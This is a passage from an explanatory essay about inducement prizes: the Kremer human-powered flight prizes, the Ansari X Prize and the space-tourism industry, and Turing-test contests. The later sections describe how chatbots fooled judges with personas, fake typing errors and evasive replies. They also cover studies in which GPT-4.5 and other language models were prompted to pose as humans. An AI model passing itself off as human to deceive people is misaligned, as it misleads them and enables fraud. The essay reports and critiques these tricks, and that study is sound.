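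Very few people fly human-powered aircraft, although Britain has an annual contest for them, the Icarus Cup. In December 2021 the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Society News* said that fewer people had flown these aircraft than had been into space, and announced a contest in which a five-second flight is enough to qualify. Some enthusiasts think critics ask too much. A Royal Aeronautical Society (2010) lecture pointed out that ballooning, skiing and windsurfing also depend on the weather, and nobody calls them impractical. That is a fair reply to the objection that the aircraft need calm mornings, but it doesn't address how few people fly them.

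### From pedals to solar power

An aircraft built only to win a prize can still teach its builders something, and MacCready's supporters have a good case that the Condor did. His company, AeroVironment, later built the Solar Challenger, which flew 163 miles from near Paris to England in 1981 on sunlight alone. It then developed Pathfinder, an uncrewed solar aircraft that climbed above 70,000 feet in 1997. Like the Condor, both had to stay up on very little power and had large, light wings. MacCready said that the human-powered aircraft had "spawned a big list of projects," including battery-powered vehicles. He was not a neutral witness, but the same company and many of the same methods connect the aircraft.

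While the figure-of-eight prize was still open, *The Prospects for Man-Powered Flight* argued that attempts to win it might produce important gains like these for other branches of aviation. The prize criteria did not include such gains, and the race to win sometimes hindered them. Burke wrote that the Condor project offered many chances for interesting research, but that MacCready "resolutely put them aside" to concentrate on the prize. As a result, some of the basic technical data that engineers would expect for a new aircraft don't exist.

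In his lecture with MacCready, Langford similarly complained that while prizes gave teams a focus, they also rewarded "quick and dirty" work. After winning the speed prize, his group at MIT set out, with no prize on offer, to see how far a human-powered aircraft could fly. It fitted a prototype with many instruments, and NASA paid for some of the research. In April 1988 the group's Daedalus flew 72 miles from Crete to Santorini in about four hours. Langford and some of his colleagues then used what they had learned to build Perseus, a robotic aircraft for studying the ozone layer, which carried 220 pounds to about 50,000 feet. Perseus came most directly from the Daedalus project, though Kremer's prizes had given many of these engineers their start.

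## The Ansari X Prize and space tourism

Kremer's rules let MacCready win with an aircraft that was useless for anything else. The founders of the Ansari X Prize chose rules that they hoped would lead their winner to start an industry. SpaceShipOne, a small rocket plane that Burt Rutan designed, won the $10 million on 4 October 2004. As of December 2026, neither of the two companies that have taken passengers on suborbital flights is flying.

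### Rules meant to produce a business

In 1995, the X Prize Foundation set itself the goal "to make space travel safe, affordable and accessible to everyone" by creating a personal spaceflight industry. This wording comes from Scientific American's *Policy Leader of the Year*, published in January 2008, after the prize was awarded. But it fits what Diamandis told Congress beforehand about a large market for trips into space.

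The foundation announced the prize, modeled on the Orteig Prize, in May 1996, but didn't yet have the money to pay a winner. In 2002, the technology entrepreneur Anousheh Ansari and her brother-in-law Amir agreed to put up the funds. Anousheh had dreamed of going into space since her childhood in Iran.

To win, a privately funded team had to build a spaceship with room for three adults, each up to 188 centimetres tall and 90 kilograms, as HowStuffWorks' *Behind the X Prize* explains. The ship had to climb to 100 kilometres, return safely and repeat the flight within two weeks. Between flights the team could replace no more than 10 percent of the ship, not counting propellant.

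The foundation had a reason for each rule. The private funding rule kept out governments, which could have won with a vehicle that no business could afford to run. At 100 kilometres a ship is in space by the usual international definition, but it doesn't fall back fast enough to need an exotic heat shield. The three-seat rule meant the winner would have seats to sell. The two-week limit was meant to keep costs down, since a team would have time for little more than refuelling and light maintenance between flights.

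These rules were much closer to the sponsor's ambition than Kremer's would have been, but they still left out most of it. They did not limit the fare or the ship's development cost, and they were a weak test of safety. A ship that crashed on one flight in four would still have a 56 percent chance of completing two flights in a row (0.75 × 0.75), but no airline could operate with a crash rate anywhere near that high.

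### Two flights in five days

The carrier aircraft White Knight took SpaceShipOne to about 14 kilometres and released it. The pilot lit a motor that burned rubber with nitrous oxide, climbed steeply, and coasted to the top of the arc after the motor shut down. For the descent, the pilot folded the rear of the wings upwards. This made the craft fall belly first, like a shuttlecock, and lose speed high up where the air is thin.

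Mike Melvill made the first prize flight on 29 September 2004 and reached 102,870 metres, less than 3 percent above the requirement. The craft began to roll rapidly on the way up. In *Flying High*, Rutan recalls that the team eventually attributed the rolls to poor directional stability as the craft left the atmosphere, and perhaps to Melvill using too much rudder. The engineers changed the rudder sequence for the climb. Brian Binnie flew on 4 October without any rolling and reached 111,911 metres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *X Prize Upate* (2004). That beat the 108,000 metres that the X-15, an American government rocket plane, reached in 1963.

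Both pilots flew alone. The rules allowed this, because a team could carry either two passengers or their weight in ballast along with the pilot, as Brekke (2004) reported for Wired in *SpaceShipOne Wins the X Prize*. *Ansari X prize*, on the reference site daviddarling.info, describes the ballast option as a later change to the rules. Rutan gives the load on Binnie's flight as 270 kilograms including the pilot, which equals three adults at the 90 kilograms each set by the rules. SpaceShipOne had already passed 100 kilometres on 21 June, but that flight couldn't count because it didn't carry the extra load.

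Allowing ballast was a humane decision, because these were test flights and the rolling on 29 September frightened even people who had watched many launches. It also meant that a prize for starting passenger travel went to a ship that had never carried a passenger. SpaceShipOne made its last flight on 4 October, still without having carried one, and now hangs in the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum in Washington.

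Unlike the Gossamer Condor, SpaceShipOne was not built solely to win a prize. A week before the win, Richard Branson, the head of the Virgin Group, had announced that he would license its technology for a space tourism company, Virgin Galactic. The project had cost its backer, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, more than twice the prize money, so the income from the licence mattered. Rutan planned larger ships based on the same design, and Virgin Galactic later flew one.

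### Why orbit is so much harder

SpaceShipOne went up and came straight back down. Raising each kilogram to a height h takes roughly gh of energy, where g is the strength of gravity. For 100 kilometres, that is 9.8 × 100,000, or about 1 million joules (1 megajoule).

A craft in orbit also has to travel sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. At a height of 200 kilometres this takes a speed v of about 7.8 kilometres per second. The energy per kilogram is then

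E = ½v² + gh ≈ 30 + 2 = 32 megajoules

or about 33 times as much as the prize flight needed, and nearly all of it goes into speed. That is below Diamandis's figure of 50, and IEEE Spectrum suggested perhaps 100 for energy and complexity together.

Fuel makes the gap harder to close because a rocket has to lift the fuel it will burn later. If its exhaust leaves at speed u, then reaching a speed v requires a starting mass e^(v/u) times the final mass. Coasting up to 100 kilometres takes an initial speed of about 1.4 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, and ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the burn, the suborbital rocket needs about 0.6 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram it delivers. The orbital rocket needs about 12.5. A returning orbital craft must then shed all 32 megajoules per kilogram, mostly as heat, so it needs the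 kind of heat shield that the foundation's choice of altitude made unnecessary.

SpaceShipOne could not reach low-Earth orbit, but some accounts of the prize get this wrong. *Policy Leader of the Year*, which also records the foundation's goal, describes SpaceShipOne as a space plane that could. A reader who believes this will think a private team had matched the Russian Soyuz in 2004 for a few tens of millions of dollars.

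### Seventeen years to the first paying passenger

Rutan wrote soon after the win that Virgin's ships might begin commercial operations by the end of the decade, and that he would be on the first commercial flight. Branson was putting in about $100 million. IEEE Spectrum reported that companies in several countries expected to be operating profitably within five years.

In July 2007, an explosion during a ground test of nitrous oxide equipment killed three employees of Scaled Composites, Rutan's company, in Mojave, California. Virgin Galactic unveiled its first passenger ship, SpaceShipTwo Enterprise, in 2009, but it didn't fly under rocket power until 2013.

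In 2014, for the prize's tenth anniversary, Loretta Hidalgo Whitesides described the time as "the moment just before Virgin Galactic begins commercial service" in Scientific American's *How the Ansari X Prize Altered the Trajectory of Human Spaceflight*. At the end of that October, Enterprise broke up on its fourth powered test flight, killing the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, and injuring the pilot, Peter Siebold. Federal investigators found that Alsbury had unlocked the folding tail too early, and faulted Scaled Composites for not protecting the ship against a single human error. The folding tail came from SpaceShipOne and had worked on both prize flights, but two flights are too few to expose a weakness that depends on a pilot's rare mistake.

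Another company, Blue Origin, which Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had started in 2000, carried the first paying passenger. Its New Shepard is a capsule on top of a rocket that lands upright, and is not based on Rutan's design. Its first crewed flight, in July 2021, carried Bezos, his brother Mark, the aviator Wally Funk and 18-year-old Oliver Daemen, according to WRVO's *Blue Origin pauses space tourism flights to focus on lunar lander* (2026). Daemen was the paying customer. Branson had flown nine days earlier on Virgin's second ship, Unity, but Virgin's first commercial flight, for the Italian Air Force, came in June 2023, and its first tourists flew that August.

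Unity is the closest thing to a working version of SpaceShipOne, and by the prize's own rules it did worse in two respects:

| Rule | What it was for | SpaceShipOne, 2004 | Unity in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Seats to sell | One pilot and ballast | Two pilots and up to four passengers |
| 100 km | Reaching space without a severe re-entry | 102.9 km and 111.9 km | Above 80 km, but never 100 km |
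| Two flights in two weeks | A low cost per flight | Five days apart | About four weeks apart at best |

Virgin could advertise Unity's flights as spaceflights because the United States puts the boundary of space at 50 miles (80.5 kilometres). The slower turnaround is more important. The foundation had hoped that a ship able to fly twice in two weeks would be cheap to run. But Rutan's team needed to do it only once, with its best people working as hard as they could and $10 million at stake, while an airline has to keep up that pace for years.

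Blue Origin reports that New Shepard has carried 98 people above 100 kilometres. Unity took Branson and 31 others above 50 miles on 12 flights, according to collectSPACE's *Apeiron* (2026). Together they carried about 130 people, some of them staff or guests who didn't pay. Even if all of them had flown between July 2021 and January 2026, the average would be fewer than 30 a year. Rutan had wanted many thousands of people to fly, rather than the ten or so government astronauts who flew each year at the time.

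Fares have also moved away from the goal. Virgin sold its first seats for about $200,000. *Space Tourism in 2026* (2026), by the investment site Nexithon Technologies, lists later prices of $450,000 in 2021, $600,000 in 2023 and $750,000 in 2026. By November 2026 Virgin was asking $850,000, more than double the original price even after inflation.

Diamandis was right about part of the market, since many people will pay high prices for a few minutes in space. Virgin sold out its $750,000 seats, and Blue Origin says its backlog of customers would take years to fly. The companies have had much more trouble building ships that can carry passengers often, safely and at a profit, and the prize tested very little of this.

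### Two companies, neither flying

Blue Origin flew New Shepard on 22 January 2026 with five paying customers and an employee who had taken a sixth customer's place, according to isstracker.pl's *Blue Origin halts New Shepard flights*. Eight days later, although it had a working rocket and waiting customers, the company announced a pause of "no less than two years" to put its resources into landing people on the Moon. In November, International Business Times' *Jeff Bezos Space Ride Prices Resurface at $200,000-Plus* (2026) reported that would-be passengers still had no confirmed ticket price or date for flights to resume.

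Virgin Galactic stopped flying in June 2024 and retired Unity to concentrate on a new class of ship. The first, Apeiron, reached the company's base in New Mexico on 28 October 2026, carried beneath its carrier aircraft. In *Virgin Galactic Flies Next-Gen Space Plane to New Home With New Name*, Boyle (2026) calls it the company's third-generation rocket ship and traces its line back to SpaceShipOne. The company says that each new ship could fly up to twice a week and last for more than 500 missions. Flying that often would finally meet the aim behind the X Prize's two-week rule, but Apeiron hasn't yet made a glide flight.

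Virgin Galactic has repeatedly delayed the start of its commercial flights. In March it told investors that they would begin in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Virgin Galactic, 2026), and in May it still promised a first spaceflight in that quarter. In August it moved the start of service to February 2027. In November it postponed the start again, to early in the second quarter of 2027, with the glide flight due in January, according to Jspace News' *Virgin Galactic moves first commercial flight to early Q2 2027* (2026).

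The company may not have enough money for many more delays. Its annual report, filed in March, listed its ability to continue as a going concern among its risks. In the quarterly report filed in November, management concluded that there was substantial doubt about whether it could keep going for another 12 months. Accounting rules required management to leave planned revenue and fundraising out of that judgement, so it isn't a forecast of bankruptcy. Jspace News reports quarterly revenue of $0.4 million, a net loss of $59 million, and cash and securities of $184 million at the end of September, down from $286 million three months earlier. Virgin expected to use another $80 million to $90 million by the end of the year, which would leave it with about $100 million unless it raised more. It has arranged to sell up to $250 million in new shares.

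If the company survives, it hopes to reach 125 missions a year with its first two ships, a large number for this business. At six passengers per mission, it would carry 750 people a year, enough to clear its list of more than 700 reservations in about twelve months. Those reservations are worth about $237 million in future revenue, or roughly $340,000 each, so many of the customers must have booked at older, lower prices.

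The lag between the award and the goal depends on how much of the goal one counts. The first paying suborbital passenger flew 16 years and 9 months after the award. But the foundation promised travel that was affordable and open to everyone. That hasn't happened, and prices were further from affordable in 2026 than in 2004.

### What the prize changed

The foundation, now called XPRIZE, takes a much more favourable view. It credits the prize with making private space travel commercially viable and launching a $2 billion industry. It doesn't explain the figure, and "commercially viable" is hard to reconcile with Virgin Galactic's accounts. Anousheh Ansari told Whitesides that the prize had "kick started a whole new industry for private space companies." Both women were well placed to see what the prize had done but had reasons to think well of it, since Ansari paid for it and Whitesides disclosed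 that her own husband was then Virgin Galactic's chief executive.

Some of the prize's effects are easy to document. Branson invested in the winning design. Whitesides interviewed Barbara Schloss, an intern at Virgin Galactic who had watched the launch at age 11, painted the two craft on her closet doors and gone on to study aerospace engineering at MIT. The prize drew 26 teams from seven countries. *Policy Leader of the Year* puts their combined spending at more than $100 million, although the foundation's spokesman had given a figure of a little over $60 million.

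In April 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration gave Scaled Composites the first licence for crewed suborbital rocket flights. In December Congress passed a law that lets paying passengers fly at their own risk once the operator has told them about the dangers. The House had passed an earlier version in March, before SpaceShipOne had been to space, so the win can't have started the process, but the approaching contest probably sped it up. The law also stopped the agency from writing most passenger-safety rules for eight years, which Congress has since extended several times. This made it easier to start a business but somewhat undermined the "safe" part of the foundation's goal.

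Luciano Kay, then a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to study the prize's effects more systematically. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay 2011) examines the Ansari X Prize, a NASA contest for lunar landers, and the US military's robot-car races. Kay collected documents, sent out questionnaires, and interviewed participants, prize managers and industry experts. According to the publisher's summary, Kay's later book, *Technological Innovation and Prize Incentives*, adds visits to teams' workplaces and a fourth contest, the Google Lunar X Prize.

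Kay found that entrants wanted knowledge, a reputation and a way into a possible market as well as the cash. Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win $10 million. A foundation official told Kay that the foundation had chosen a purse large enough to interest newcomers but too small to attract the established aerospace companies. This was a clever choice for a contest meant to show what small private teams could do, but it also meant that most entrants lacked the money to turn a prototype into a transport business. The winner needed funding first from Allen and then from Branson.

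Kay also observes that all three prizes dealt with developing and demonstrating a technology, not with selling it. Kay reports from a 2010 interview with an official that the X Prize aimed to show that private spaceflight was feasible, change public opinion about what private industry could do, and create business opportunities. The prize achieved the first aim on the day of the award and probably the second soon afterwards. These aims are more modest than the 1995 goal, though, and the official described them after the contest had ended.

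The study is better evidence about why teams entered than about what would have happened without the prize. Kay chose cases that people already regarded as successes, and the people best able to answer the questions had run the contests or competed in them. Rutan writes that by the mid-1990s he had given up waiting for NASA to make spaceflight affordable and had decided to start things himself. So he might have built something like SpaceShipOne without the prize, but its deadline and purse must have made it easier to find a backer and finish by 2004. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs prizes, concedes that evidence on whether the results of prizes would have happened anyway is still emerging, partly because prizes differ so much.

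### Orbital flight

Space tourism and SpaceX both began before SpaceShipOne won the prize. This weakens the broadest claim for the prize, that it led to everything private companies have done in space since, including SpaceX's flights to orbit. Dennis Tito, an American businessman, paid a reported $20 million to ride a Soyuz to the International Space Station in April 2001, more than three years before the win. Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, so the win can't have been the reason for the company, though the contest, which the foundation announced in 1996, may have encouraged him and his early investors.

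Ansari, who had paid for a prize meant to open space to private travellers, reached space on a Soyuz, a rocket that the Soviet government had developed decades earlier. A travel company, Space Adventures, had invited her to train in Russia as the backup for a Japanese customer, Daisuke Enomoto. Doctors disqualified Enomoto in August 2006, and she took his place on a launch four weeks later.

Robert Bigelow, a hotel owner who wanted customers for private space stations, tried to repeat the X Prize's success in orbit. According to *Rules Set for $50 Million 'America's Space Prize'*, he offered $50 million for a craft that could take five people to 400 kilometres, complete two orbits and repeat the flight within 60 days. The deadline was 10 January 2010, and *America's Space Prize* records that nobody claimed the money. Bigelow had offered five times the X Prize's purse for a task that needs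 more than thirty times the energy, so Holtz-Eakin's warning about risky objectives and small purses also applies.

SpaceX first carried people to orbit in 2020, and private customers in 2021. A NASA contract worth up to $2.6 billion, more than fifty times Bigelow's offer, paid SpaceX to finish its Dragon capsule and fly astronauts in it. NASA needed a way to reach its space station and, unlike the prize sponsors, was prepared to pay for the development. Nexithon Technologies puts the price of an orbital seat in 2026 at about $55 million.

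## Turing-test contests and programs that exploited the judges

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, wanted to encourage machines that think. There is no agreed way to measure thinking, unlike the height of a ship's flight in the X Prize, so he used a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. In 1991 he put up the prize money for the first of a long series of contests. The winning program told jokes and turned the judges' own sentences into replies, and half of the judges took it for a person.

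### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the "imitation game". A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Most later versions leave out the man and the woman and ask the interrogator to tell a person from a machine.

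The interrogator may ask about anything, and Turing's examples include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. His imaginary witness declines to write the sonnet, takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. It finds checkmate in 15 seconds. Turing didn't comment on the arithmetic error, but a machine posing as a person would have good reason to make one.

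Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, not his criterion. The two differ greatly, because an interrogator who is right 70 times in 100 can usually spot the machine, while guessing would be right only 50 times. But a rule that a program must fool 30 percent of the judges for five minutes is easy to check, and people later treated it as Turing's pass mark.

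### The first Loebner contest

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees at the first contest, criticised it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). According to the entry form, the prize was meant to further "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior." Loebner himself told the New York Times that he favoured 100 percent unemployment because he wanted computers to do all the work.

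Loebner promised $100,000 to the first program to pass the full Turing test. He also insisted that a contest be held and a prize awarded every year, so the annual prize went to the best entrant, with no minimum standard. The organising committee included the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s. The committee knew that no existing program could pass the full test, so it limited each conversation to a single topic, chosen by the entrant, and required the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile."

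The contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The committee had recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and made sure none had special expertise in computing. Each judge was supposed to spend about 15 minutes at each of ten terminals, six connected to programs and four to people. Equipment failures left only two of the four people able to take part and caused a delay that cut each conversation to about seven minutes. The programs' topics included burgundy wines, dry martinis and second-grade school. The two people talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing.

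Each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The $1,500 prize went to the program with the best average rank of the six, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist. Five of the ten judges put it on the human side of the line. Judges put the other five programs there only three times in total.

PC Therapist easily passed the 30 percent mark, and Weintraub advertised it as the "first to pass the Turing Test." But on average the judges ranked both people above every program. The loss of terminals had also introduced a flaw. The judges knew that at least two terminals had people behind them, and now exactly two did. A judge who ranked a program above either person therefore had to classify that program as human too. Shieber and the contest's director, Robert Epstein, argued about how much this mattered,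 but their estimates of how many errors it caused were close, at one or two.

Cynthia Clay, a human participant who answered the questions about Shakespeare, knew so much that three judges (two, by another account) also mistook her for a computer.

### How the programs hid their lack of understanding

Most of the tricks came from ELIZA, which looked for a keyword in what someone typed, swapped the pronouns and returned the sentence as a question or a prompt. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come, ELIZA answered, "Your boyfriend made you come here." Weizenbaum had cast it as the kind of psychotherapist who reflects patients' statements back to them, so the echoes seemed like therapeutic technique. The organisers of the Loebner contest used ELIZA to interview would-be judges. Seibel's *Turing Test, Etc* (1992), an essay based on the contest's transcripts, reports that more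 than half of the applicants thought it was a person, although it ran on a laptop with no wires attached.

PC Therapist added thousands of stock quotations to this method. When it had no sensible answer, it could produce an unrelated remark. A judge in a later contest asked it who Muddy Waters was, and it replied with a quip about people who drink only water, apparently because the blues singer's surname had matched a keyword. The program also often ended its replies with a question, such as "Does that question interest you?", which kept the conversation going and left the judge to supply the next idea.

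The judges in 1991 saw every keystroke as it happened, so Weintraub made his program type wrong letters, back up and correct them. Another entrant copied the idea less carefully, and its program retyped the correction ten times faster than any human could. A judge might take either kind of typing as a sign of a person, though neither had anything to do with understanding.

The most effective trick was choosing a persona for which bad answers were normal. Weintraub's topic for PC Therapist was "whimsical conversation," which, as Shieber noted, is a style of talking and not a topic. Judges could take the program's nonsense as whimsy and its occasional fitting replies as wit. Another program played a seven-year-old girl named Lori. She told one judge "Acts are the way we make changes" twice, in answer to separate questions about maths and reading. That judge found her irritating, but another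 classified her as human.

Shieber named the method "PARRY's finesse," after a program by Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. Colby had shown psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. Critics said this was because paranoid patients also give evasive and irrelevant answers. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, a model of a patient who never replies, which he said could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

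Thomas Whalen's program had a more careful persona but came second to PC Therapist in the 1995 contest. It played a cleaner who feared losing his job. He was barely literate and worked nights, which explained why he knew nothing about books, newspapers or evening television. Whalen had written a story for the cleaner to tell, with answers ready for the likely questions. But he refused to use non sequiturs, so when a judge strayed from the story, the program gave replies like "Huh?" and "Beats me."

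### Bigger springs

Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and "heartily deserved to win", and he blamed the contest. After the award he asked Weintraub how a judge could have unmasked PC Therapist. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times. Both tactics would have broken the rule against trickery.

Shieber also argued that limiting the topic didn't make the task easier to define. A judge who asks about Washington might reasonably go on to ask about its zoo, food or architecture, and the referees could not agree on where the topic ended. He argued that narrowing the subject doesn't simplify the kind of understanding required, either. He compared limiting the topic to building a calculating machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would be no easier than building one that multiplies all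 numbers.

Shieber's main objection was that the prize had come too early. He praised Kremer's prize for human-powered flight because its purpose was clear and its task lay just beyond the technology of the day. He then imagined a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, with a yearly contest and a guaranteed winner. The first winner wears big springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and 25 years later the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in human flight. Epstein had made a similar remark about conversation programs after the 1991 contest. In Shieber's view, the research that would eventually matter was happening elsewhere and would not improve anyone's chances in next year's contest.

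Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his primary purpose had been to develop the Turing test, which philosophers had discussed for decades without anyone trying it. He also hoped to advance AI and to see whether one person's small effort could stimulate a whole field. He thought an annual prize gave people time for long-term work, because there would always be another contest, and that if the early winners were primitive, others would be encouraged to enter. He added that a serious effort to fly with springs might have led to better springs, and so to more comfortable coaches.

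Loebner has a point that the contest exposed practical problems with the Turing test that nobody had met while it was only a thought experiment, but his argument about long-term work is weaker. A reward of $1,500 or $2,000 a year can pay for a few weeks of clever programming but not ten years of research, and the results support Shieber. The number of programs fell from six in 1991 to three in 1992, when Weintraub won again with the topic "men vs. women." PC Therapist won four of the first five contests.

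The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995 and let the judges ask trick questions. All of the judges that year worked in or around the computer industry, and the programs did much worse than before. PC Therapist still won because the contest had to name a winner.

### A winner built in a month

Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer, set out to show that the contest was futile by winning it with a program he had written in a month. He described the work in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997). He began in February 1996 by reading the transcripts of all the earlier contests. He found that judges usually ended questions with a question mark, and that most questions began with a word like "what" or "where." He also found that long replies seemed more human than short ones, and that programs gave themselves away most when they repeated themselves word for word.

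His program, HeX, took each sentence and tried a series of methods until one gave it a reply:

1. It looked for keywords and searched a database for a ready-made answer that it hadn't yet used.
2. It checked for common traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. It generated random text by choosing each word according to which words tended to follow the previous two in its sample texts. It used the result only if it contained enough of the judge's keywords.
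4. It fitted the judge's words into one of hundreds of templates. Asked what a glooble was, it could say that it didn't know what a glooble was.
5. If all of this failed, it accused the judge of bad grammar.

None of these steps required the program to work out what the judge meant. The second step targeted the kind of question that the new rules had allowed. Hutchens gave HeX his own biography, so it could chat about Perth and complain about the cold in New York, and it fooled several doctoral students who already knew it was a program. HeX won the 1996 contest, according to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*. The Gossamer Condor was also purpose-built to win a prize, but it did achieve human-powered flight.

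### The medals that nobody won

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that the contest would end when somebody won the grand prize. Minsky would then owe the winner $100, so Loebner announced him as a co-sponsor.

The prize committee had a more serious falling-out with Loebner and resigned as a group. Loebner recalled in a 2001 email that he then required the grand-prize winner to handle sound and images as well as text, which drew a "fire storm of protest" from AI enthusiasts online. Hutchens complained that this was so far beyond the technology of the time that it removed the main reason for entering. The contest later offered a $25,000 silver medal for passing by text alone and the $100,000 gold medal for passing with sound and images too. The best program each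 year won a bronze medal.

Programmers kept winning the bronze. In 2004 the program ALICE won it for the third time in five years, according to Grand Text Auto's *Um, Who is saying me won the LOEBNER PRIZE?* (2004). A British AI society took over the contest in 2014 and held it at Bletchley Park, where Turing had broken German codes during the war (*Loebner Prize* (2019)). Loebner died in 2016, and the last contest took place in 2019, without anyone having won the silver or the gold.

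### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading ran a Turing-test contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations, and ten of them, or 33 percent, took a program called Eugene Goostman for a person. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, and gave the pass mark as 30 percent.

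The result was weak evidence that the program had met even that narrow target. With only 30 judges, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the program's true rate could easily have been well below the threshold. The threshold itself came from a forecast Turing made and was not part of his test.

Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko gave their program, Eugene, the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who spoke English as a second language. Veselov explained that a boy of that age could claim to know anything but could be forgiven for not knowing everything. Eugene's second language excused odd grammar and misunderstandings, and his age also excused silly jokes and sudden changes of subject. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it guessed between two and four, perhaps three, and then asked about his line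 of work.

That reply combines a persona with a question in return, as the programs of 1991 did. To catch Eugene, a judge had to decide that no 13-year-old would give such an answer, which is hard to be sure of after five minutes. A real teenager from Odessa could also have answered properly when it mattered, but the judges had little time to find out whether Eugene could.

### Language models and the persona

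Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, later did much better than Eugene. They were not based on the Loebner winners, and their development owed little to contests of this kind, so Shieber had guessed correctly about where progress would come from.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first used a simpler test in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, with the best of several prompts, passed in 49.7 percent of games. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), it passed in 54 percent. Interrogators in both studies recognised real people as human only about two-thirds of the time, so a machine can do as well as a person without convincing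 every interrogator.

Jones and Bergen then moved to a three-party test, closer to Turing's. They released the first results in 2025 and published them, with a longer replication, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be picked as the person half the time. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games.

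The researchers gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 two kinds of instructions. In the short version, they told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and they gave it background such as recent news. In the persona version, they also told it to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

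| Machine | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | By online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 exceeded Turing's actual criterion, since interrogators picked it over the real person almost three times in four. Among the online participants, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of the mark that had made Eugene Goostman famous.

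Unlike the early winners, GPT-4.5 could write the sonnet, do the sum and discuss the chess game. Yet its score rose from 36 to 73 percent when the researchers told it what sort of person to imitate, with no change in its knowledge or reasoning. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. If the test measured intelligence, GPT-4o's result would be a false negative.

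Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the result. They argue that all programs need some instructions, and that a language model with none would admit to being an AI. That is a fair reply, because the prompt only described a character and the model still had to hold the conversation. Eugene's age excused him for knowing too little, whereas GPT-4.5's persona had to keep it from seeming to know too much. Interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were less good at working out for themselves how to do it.

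Jones and Bergen's second argument is harder to accept. They write that a machine can't succeed in a three-party test by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it is up against. But a trick can beat a real person if the judge is looking for the wrong thing. The judges relied heavily on style, and only about 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning of the kind Turing had imagined. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play a slangy 19-year-old too.

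In an experiment in Finland described in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the formal written language. They asked the model to write its own persona prompt, which reduced their part in its performance. At the end of 36 games, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. The model had learned to write casually, but judges still took colloquial language as a sign of a human. They did so in 23 of their assessments during the games, and only 2 of those were right. In 15 they had picked the machine, and the other 6 were too unsure to count.

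A study of 36 games can't show that the judges had no ability to spot the machine. Given the margin of error, their true accuracy could be about two-thirds. But the study does weaken the idea that the result depends on American judges or on researchers' carefully written prompt.

Jones and Bergen think the test now measures how well a machine fits people's expectations of a human, and whether it can stand in for one without anybody noticing. That matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of short conversations, but it is a different question from the one Turing hoped to replace, which was whether machines can think. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4.5 can reason would learn more by giving it problems to solve than by asking strangers whether it seems human.

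### Longer tests and hostile judges

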